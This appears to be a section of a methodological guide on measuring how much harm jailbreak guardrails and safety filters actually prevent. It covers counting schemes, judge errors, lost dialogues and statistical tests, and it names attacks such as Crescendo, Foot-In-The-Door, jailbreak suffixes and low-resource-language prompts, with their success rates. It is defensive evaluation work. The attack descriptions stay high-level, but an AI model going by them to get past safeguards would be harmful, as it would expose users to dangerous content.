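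An evaluator can partly test a user simulator on stored dialogues by having it continue unflagged conversations from a random turn. If the original users were people, the evaluator can compare the simulator's messages, and the point at which it stops, with theirs. This tests how well the simulator imitates users in ordinary conversation, but not how well it imitates their reactions to a block.

An operator with a live product can study those reactions in its logs. Suppose reviewers follow 200 users with harmful goals after their first block and find that 40 later get a harmful response. The estimate of $\rho$ is then 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. With $a$ at 25% and $b$ at 60%, delivered harm is between 34% and 41%, if the 200 users resemble those in the stored dialogues and sampling error in $a$ and $b$ is small. The reviewers also have to check for new chats and edited messages,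 or they will count some users who tried again as having given up.

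## Measuring the harm that remains and reporting the result

A block rate, the share of turns or dialogues that a filter blocks, is a poor measure of how much harm the filter prevents, because many blocks only replace the chat model's own refusals. A dialogue that the filter lets through may still end harmlessly because the model itself refuses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed sent Vicuna-7B 100 harmful requests in three forms, with and without a guard model that screened both prompts and responses.

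| Form of the request | Prompts the guard blocked | Harmful answers without the guard | Harmful answers with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 7% | 0% |
| With a fixed jailbreak suffix | 98% | 32% | 0% |
| Framed by an automated attack search | 96% | 74% | 3% |

The block rate is almost the same in each row, but the guard prevents about ten times as much harm in the last row as in the first. Vicuna seldom answered the plain requests harmfully, so the guard had little harm to prevent. The last row isn't an exact before-and-after comparison, because the attack searched for new prompts once the guard was in place.

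### Crediting the filter only with harm it prevented

Stored dialogues let an evaluator measure prevention directly, because they contain the chat model's unfiltered responses. In a separate test, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the guarded and unguarded model on the same 800 attack prompts, and their published rates imply these counts:

| | Harmful without a filter | Harmless without a filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
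| Blocked | 577 | 209 | 786 |
| Not blocked | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 588 | 212 | 800 |

The guard blocked 98% of the 800 prompts but prevented harm on only 577 of them (72%). Vicuna's own responses to the other 209 blocked prompts were harmless, so those blocks should not count as prevented harm. The guard did very well on the harmful responses, stopping 577 of 588.

In general, write $a$ for blocked and harmful, $b$ for blocked and harmless, $c$ for unblocked and harmful, and $d$ for unblocked and harmless. With $N$ attempts in total,

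$$\text{block rate} = \frac{a+b}{N}, \qquad \text{harm prevented} = \frac{a}{N}, \qquad \text{delivered harm} = \frac{c}{N}.$$

A whole dialogue belongs in the "blocked" row only if the filter blocks it before the first harmful response reaches the user. If the harmful response comes first, the dialogue counts towards $c$, even if the filter flags a later turn. In a live product, retries can lower the figure for harm prevented.

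Ranking filters by block rate can put them in the wrong order, because a filter that blocks more prompts may prevent less harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that reads the internal activations of Llama-2, a chat model that refuses far more than Vicuna. The probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the published correlations imply that it prevented at most 7% of the harm. A simple check for unusual tokens blocked 295 prompts and prevented well over half of the harm.

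Measuring the harm rate can also reveal effects that blocking can't explain. In the simulated household tests of *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o agent caused the intended hazard in 47.7% of episodes on average. With the RoboGuard guardrail, the hazard rate fell by 24 percentage points, although RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of episodes. Blocking can't prevent harm in more episodes than it interrupts, so part of the drop must have another cause, such as the agent planning differently in the guarded runs.

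### Responses that the judge refuses to score

Outcome judges are often safety-trained models, and they sometimes refuse to assess dangerous text. In the layered safeguards study, Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge returned a refusal instead of a score for 240 of 8,003 responses. The chat model had given substantive answers of about the usual length in all 240 cases. A second judge from another developer scored all 240 and found 167 of them harmful.

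Counting the 240 as harmless would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for every defence except the guard model, whose rate would have stayed at 3% because it had blocked nearly everything before it reached the judge. The undefended rate would have dropped from 74% to 66%, so the guard would have appeared to reduce attack success by 63 points instead of 71. Post-hoc filtering has the same bias, since a judge may refuse to score a dangerous response but will score the block message that replaces it.

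If $x$ of $n$ responses are harmful and $m$ have no score, the true rate is somewhere in the range

$$\frac{x}{n} \le p \le \frac{x+m}{n}.$$

With 28 of 300 responses unscored, the range for the undefended model is 66% to 75%. The evaluator can narrow it by having a second judge or human reviewers score those 28 responses.

Dropping the unscored items is no safer. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), an evaluation of a Brazilian Portuguese chat model, the judge refused to score two of the six safety items regardless of the response. The average therefore covered only four items, but nothing in the original report showed this.

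Judges can also be inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge the same text twice, the verdicts differed in 4.7% of cases, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If an evaluator judges the filtered and unfiltered copies of a dialogue separately, some unblocked responses will get two different labels, and the difference will look like an effect of the filter. Evaluators can avoid this by storing one label for each response and reusing it. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this, basing each label on a majority of five verdicts.

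### Dialogues that never finish

Evaluators can lose dialogues when the model playing the user refuses its role, as in *TACT-Bench*, or when that model's provider blocks it. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten chat models as AI companions, with 1,300 dialogues per model at each of four lengths. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. Its safety filter ended 819 of the 52,000 dialogues, and the team excluded those 819.

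Only 1.6% of dialogues were left unfinished, but they aren't a random sample. The share rises from 0.9% for one-turn dialogues to 2.0% for seven-turn dialogues, and the filter presumably reacts to dangerous content, so the unfinished dialogues may have been more harmful than the rest. The range above shows how much this could matter, since its lowest figure counts every unfinished dialogue as harmless and its highest counts every one as harmful.

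| Chat model, seven turns | Lost dialogues | Published harm rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 22 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 22 | 9.9% | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 57.9% | 56.3% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest rate whatever happened in the lost dialogues, but those dialogues could change the order of the next three models. Average harm rises from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven, far more than the lost dialogues could explain, so the study's main trend holds.

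An evaluator who kept the unfinished transcripts can narrow the range by counting those that already contain a harmful response. Rerunning the lost dialogues with another simulated user is less reliable. In a smaller test, Liao and colleagues found that 18.7% of dialogues were harmful with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.1% with GPT-4o mini, so the replacement dialogues would probably be harmful less often.

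When several filters run on the same stored dialogues, the same dialogues are missing from every filter's results. These missing dialogues can still change the difference between two filters by up to their share of all attempts, for instance if one filter would have stopped the harm in all of them and the other in none.

#### Attackers that refuse or lose interest

A full-length dialogue can also contain rounds with no attack. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, trained an attacker model and ran it against three chat models, with five conversations of up to ten rounds for each model. The attacker refused three times to write a prompt, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each refusal used up a round in which Gemini faced no attack.

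Owiredu-Ashley describes this as a loss of three of Gemini's ten possible attack turns, but Gemini's five conversations had 41 rounds, so the attacker lost 3 of 41. The effect could still be large, because the refusals fell in two conversations that ended without a successful attack. If a lost attempt would have succeeded in both, the attack success rate against Gemini would be three in five instead of one in five. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was two in five, so we can't tell from these data which model was more resistant. The evidence would be weak even without the refusals, because there was only one conversation for each goal.

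Attackers without special training can be much worse. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. In early runs of up to 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's own attacker began to copy the chat model's friendly tone after about 15 turns, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the model for its insights. An evaluator who counted those turns as resisted attacks would overstate the safety of long conversations. Checking a sample of user messages against the assigned goal would reveal the problem.

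### How the outcome judge changes the result

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rescored five multi-turn attacks and compared each attack's success rate under its own judge with its rate when three judges had to agree. On GPT-4o, Foot-In-The-Door, which asks for a little more at each turn, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Crescendo, which gradually steers a harmless conversation towards its goal, fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, reversing the ranking of the two attacks. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because requiring agreement can only reduce the count, and the strictest judge may be wrong.

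Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap when they compared judging methods in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a known refusal phrase as a success, gave attacks in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic a success rate of 96.0%. A Qwen3 model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing gave them a rate of 2.7%. Of 50 selected responses from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the harmful request back into English.

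If a guardrail classifier blocked all of these attacks, the measured reduction in harm would be 96 points under keyword matching but less than 3 under the Qwen3 judge. Delivered harm would be zero under both.

#### Working out the effect of judge errors

Write TPR (true positive rate) for the judge's recall and FPR for its false positive rate. If the true harm rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate is

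$$m = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

as Nguyen and colleagues show. If the judge's error rates are the same before and after filtering, the measured reduction in harm is the true reduction multiplied by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. Suppose a filter cuts harm from 40% to 10%, and the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. The measured rates are 38% and 17%, a drop of 21 points instead of 30.

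A judge's error rates often differ before and after filtering, because filtering changes the mix of texts it labels. For example, one judge in the HRGuard study seems to have labeled the fixed refusal as harmful help. An evaluator who labels individual responses can prevent this error by counting fixed refusals as harmless without sending them to the judge.

The judge also needs testing on harmless material. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks reported them on 61% to 70% of ordinary harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the jailbreak success rate it reported was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. It was measuring whether the chat model had complied, so it would have penalised a model for answering harmless questions, such as one about cooking.

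Comparing only the overall rates of a judge and human reviewers can hide serious disagreement. In a check by Liao and colleagues, people marked 6 of about 129 dialogues with Gemini 3.8 Flash as unsafe, and GPT-4o marked 7, but the published agreement score of 0.11 (1 would be perfect) implies that they had only one unsafe dialogue in common. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 9, further from the human count, but its agreement score was 0.79.

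*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) points out that the wording of a judge's prompt can change the reported rate of harmful responses, even when the judge is the same. The prompt should therefore stay fixed across every filter in a comparison.

### When the filter and the judge miss the same harm

Using one model as both filter and judge hides all the remaining harm. Separate models can hide part of it if they tend to miss the same responses.

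Suppose there are 100 harmful responses and the filter catches 60, a reduction of 60%. Two judges each recognise 80 of the 100:

| | Harm counted before filtering | Harm counted after filtering | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whose misses are unrelated to the filter's | 80 | 32 | 60% |
| Judge whose 20 misses are all among the filter's 40 | 80 | 20 | 75% |

The judges are equally accurate on unfiltered text, so a standard accuracy check would not distinguish them. The evaluator should also have people review a sample of the harmful-looking dialogues that the filter let through, because shared blind spots distort the results there.

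Claude Sonnet 5 labeled both the training and test data for CompanionGuard, a classifier that Liao and colleagues trained for companion chats, so any harm that Claude consistently misses would go unlabeled in both. CompanionGuard's F1 score for detecting unsafe responses was 77.5 on the team's own test set but 42.0 and 59.3 on two collections of real chats labeled by other teams. The change from synthetic to real conversations and the different shares of unsafe text probably account for part of the drop.

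However, using the same model as judge and classifier doesn't guarantee the same verdicts. When the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 the classifier's task, it matched the labels it had given as the judge only 72% of the time. Claude had the complete dialogue and knew which harmful behaviour to look for only when it was the judge.

A judge can also overlap with the attacker. In two of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks, the Qwen3 model that scored the final responses also helped write or select the prompts. Such an attack may find prompts that get high scores from the judge but produce nothing useful to a criminal. *ADVERSA* has a third kind of overlap, since the three chat models under attack also formed the panel of judges. Owiredu-Ashley recorded which verdicts came from a model judging its own responses, but 15 conversations were too few to measure any bias.

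### Uncertainty

Turns within a dialogue tend to be similar, which can also make chance patterns look like real effects. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) looked for links between 66 turn-level measures and signs of manipulation in 202 conversations. When all 11,639 turns were pooled, 81 links appeared statistically significant, but only 47 remained significant after a correction for this similarity.

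A formula from climate science gives a rough idea of the loss. If neighbouring turns have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ turns carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 200 turns are worth about 22. The correlation was highest, at 0.93, for measures that accumulate over the conversation. A classifier that rereads the whole history at each turn may well produce scores of this kind.

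#### Resampling whole dialogues

The bootstrap accounts for the correlation between turns in a dialogue without needing a formula for it. From $N$ dialogues, the evaluator draws $N$ at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn dialogue keeps all its turns, scores and labels. The evaluator recalculates the result on this sample and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated results form the confidence interval.

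If the dialogues come in groups, such as 20 versions of the same harmful goal, the evaluator should resample whole groups. When comparing filters, the evaluator should apply each draw to every filter. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) does this with 10,000 draws, applying each to all ten language versions of its conversations. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups.

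The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few groups and harm is rare. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which had 20 test items, the p-value for one effect on harmful responses was 0.025 with a standard test and 0.18 with the bootstrap. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) A few draws with almost no variation in harmful responses distorted the bootstrap calculation.

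When there are no harmful outcomes, the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero, which is too narrow. An approximate upper limit in that case is $3/N$. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of seven safeguards let through none of 300 attacks on Llama-2, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1% if the attempts were independent. But the attempts covered only 100 harmful requests, three times each, so the real limit is higher.

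None of these intervals covers the randomness of generating the dialogues. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts at a setting that should always produce the same text, and 6.3% of the responses still changed. Measuring how much the result depends on one run requires generating the whole set of dialogues again, preferably several times.

#### Paired tests

When two filters run on the same transcripts, most dialogues have the same outcome under both. The dialogues with different outcomes contain the evidence about which filter is better. Suppose that among 500 dialogues, harm gets through filter A in 60 and filter B in 45:

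| | Harm gets through B | B prevents harm, or there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Harm gets through A | 40 | 20 |
| A prevents harm, or there is none | 5 | 435 |

A test that treats the two sets of results as separate samples compares 12% with 9% and gives a p-value of about 0.12. McNemar's test uses only the 25 dialogues in which the filters differ and gives a p-value of 0.004. If the filters were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would be about as likely as getting five or fewer heads, or five or fewer tails, in 25 coin tosses.

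Alotaibi and Ahmed used this test on a defence that sends the chat model several slightly altered copies of each prompt. The defence lowered attack success from 74% to 65%, and the 95% intervals overlapped. But 43 attempts succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. The resulting p-value of 0.0003 is probably too small, because the test treated the three attempts at each harmful request as independent. Resampling the 100 requests would be safer.

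McNemar's test is less useful for comparing a filter with no filter on stored dialogues, because blocking can only remove harm from a fixed transcript, so every difference favours the filter. The evaluator should instead report an interval for how much harm the filter prevents.

Stored scores also make it easy to try 120 configurations, some of which will look good by luck. The evaluator can correct the p-values for the number of comparisons, as *evalci* does, or hold out some dialogues for the final test, as when setting the threshold.

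### What a report must state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another team would need to check an attack success rate. A post-hoc filtering study needs most of these records, and several more that describe the filter.

| What to state | Error that leaving it out can hide |
|---|---|
| The dialogues attempted, finished and lost, with the cause of each loss, for every chat model | Harmful dialogues disappear from the total, or a model looks safer because it faced fewer attacks |
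| Who or what played the user, with the limits on turns, retries and restarts | A larger search looks like a better attack; in *MT-JailBench*, one attack's success on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8% under tighter limits |
| The chat model's version, system prompt and sampling settings | The filter gets credit for a change in the chat model's own refusals |
| The classifier's version, policy and prompt, and the exact text it read for each decision | Later turns leak into earlier scores, or the software silently cuts long dialogues |
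| The sides screened, the thresholds, and the data that determined them | The evaluator chose the threshold on the test dialogues |
| The rule for unreadable classifier output | Software failures count as correct decisions |
| The block-propagation rule, and whether every filter had the same one | A difference between rules looks like a difference between filters |
| All four counts of blocked or unblocked against harmful or harmless | Blocks that replaced the model's own refusals count as prevented harm |
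| The unit and total behind each percentage: turns or dialogues, responses shown or attempts | A filter seems to improve or worsen only because the total changed |
| False positives on harmless dialogues, with their source and length | A filter that blocks almost everything looks safe |
| The judge's version, prompt and definition of harm, and any role it had in filtering, training or attacking | The judge and the filter miss the same harm, or the attack has learned to satisfy the judge |
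| The judge's errors against human labels, on harmful and harmless responses | The judge is measuring compliance instead of harm |
| The number of responses the judge refused to score, and how they counted | The most dangerous responses count as harmless |
| The unit of resampling, the number of complete runs, and the number of configurations tried | Similar turns, one lucky run or one lucky configuration makes the result look certain |
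| A file with each dialogue's identifier, scores, flags and harm labels | Nobody can run a paired test, apply another blocking rule or find a calculation error |
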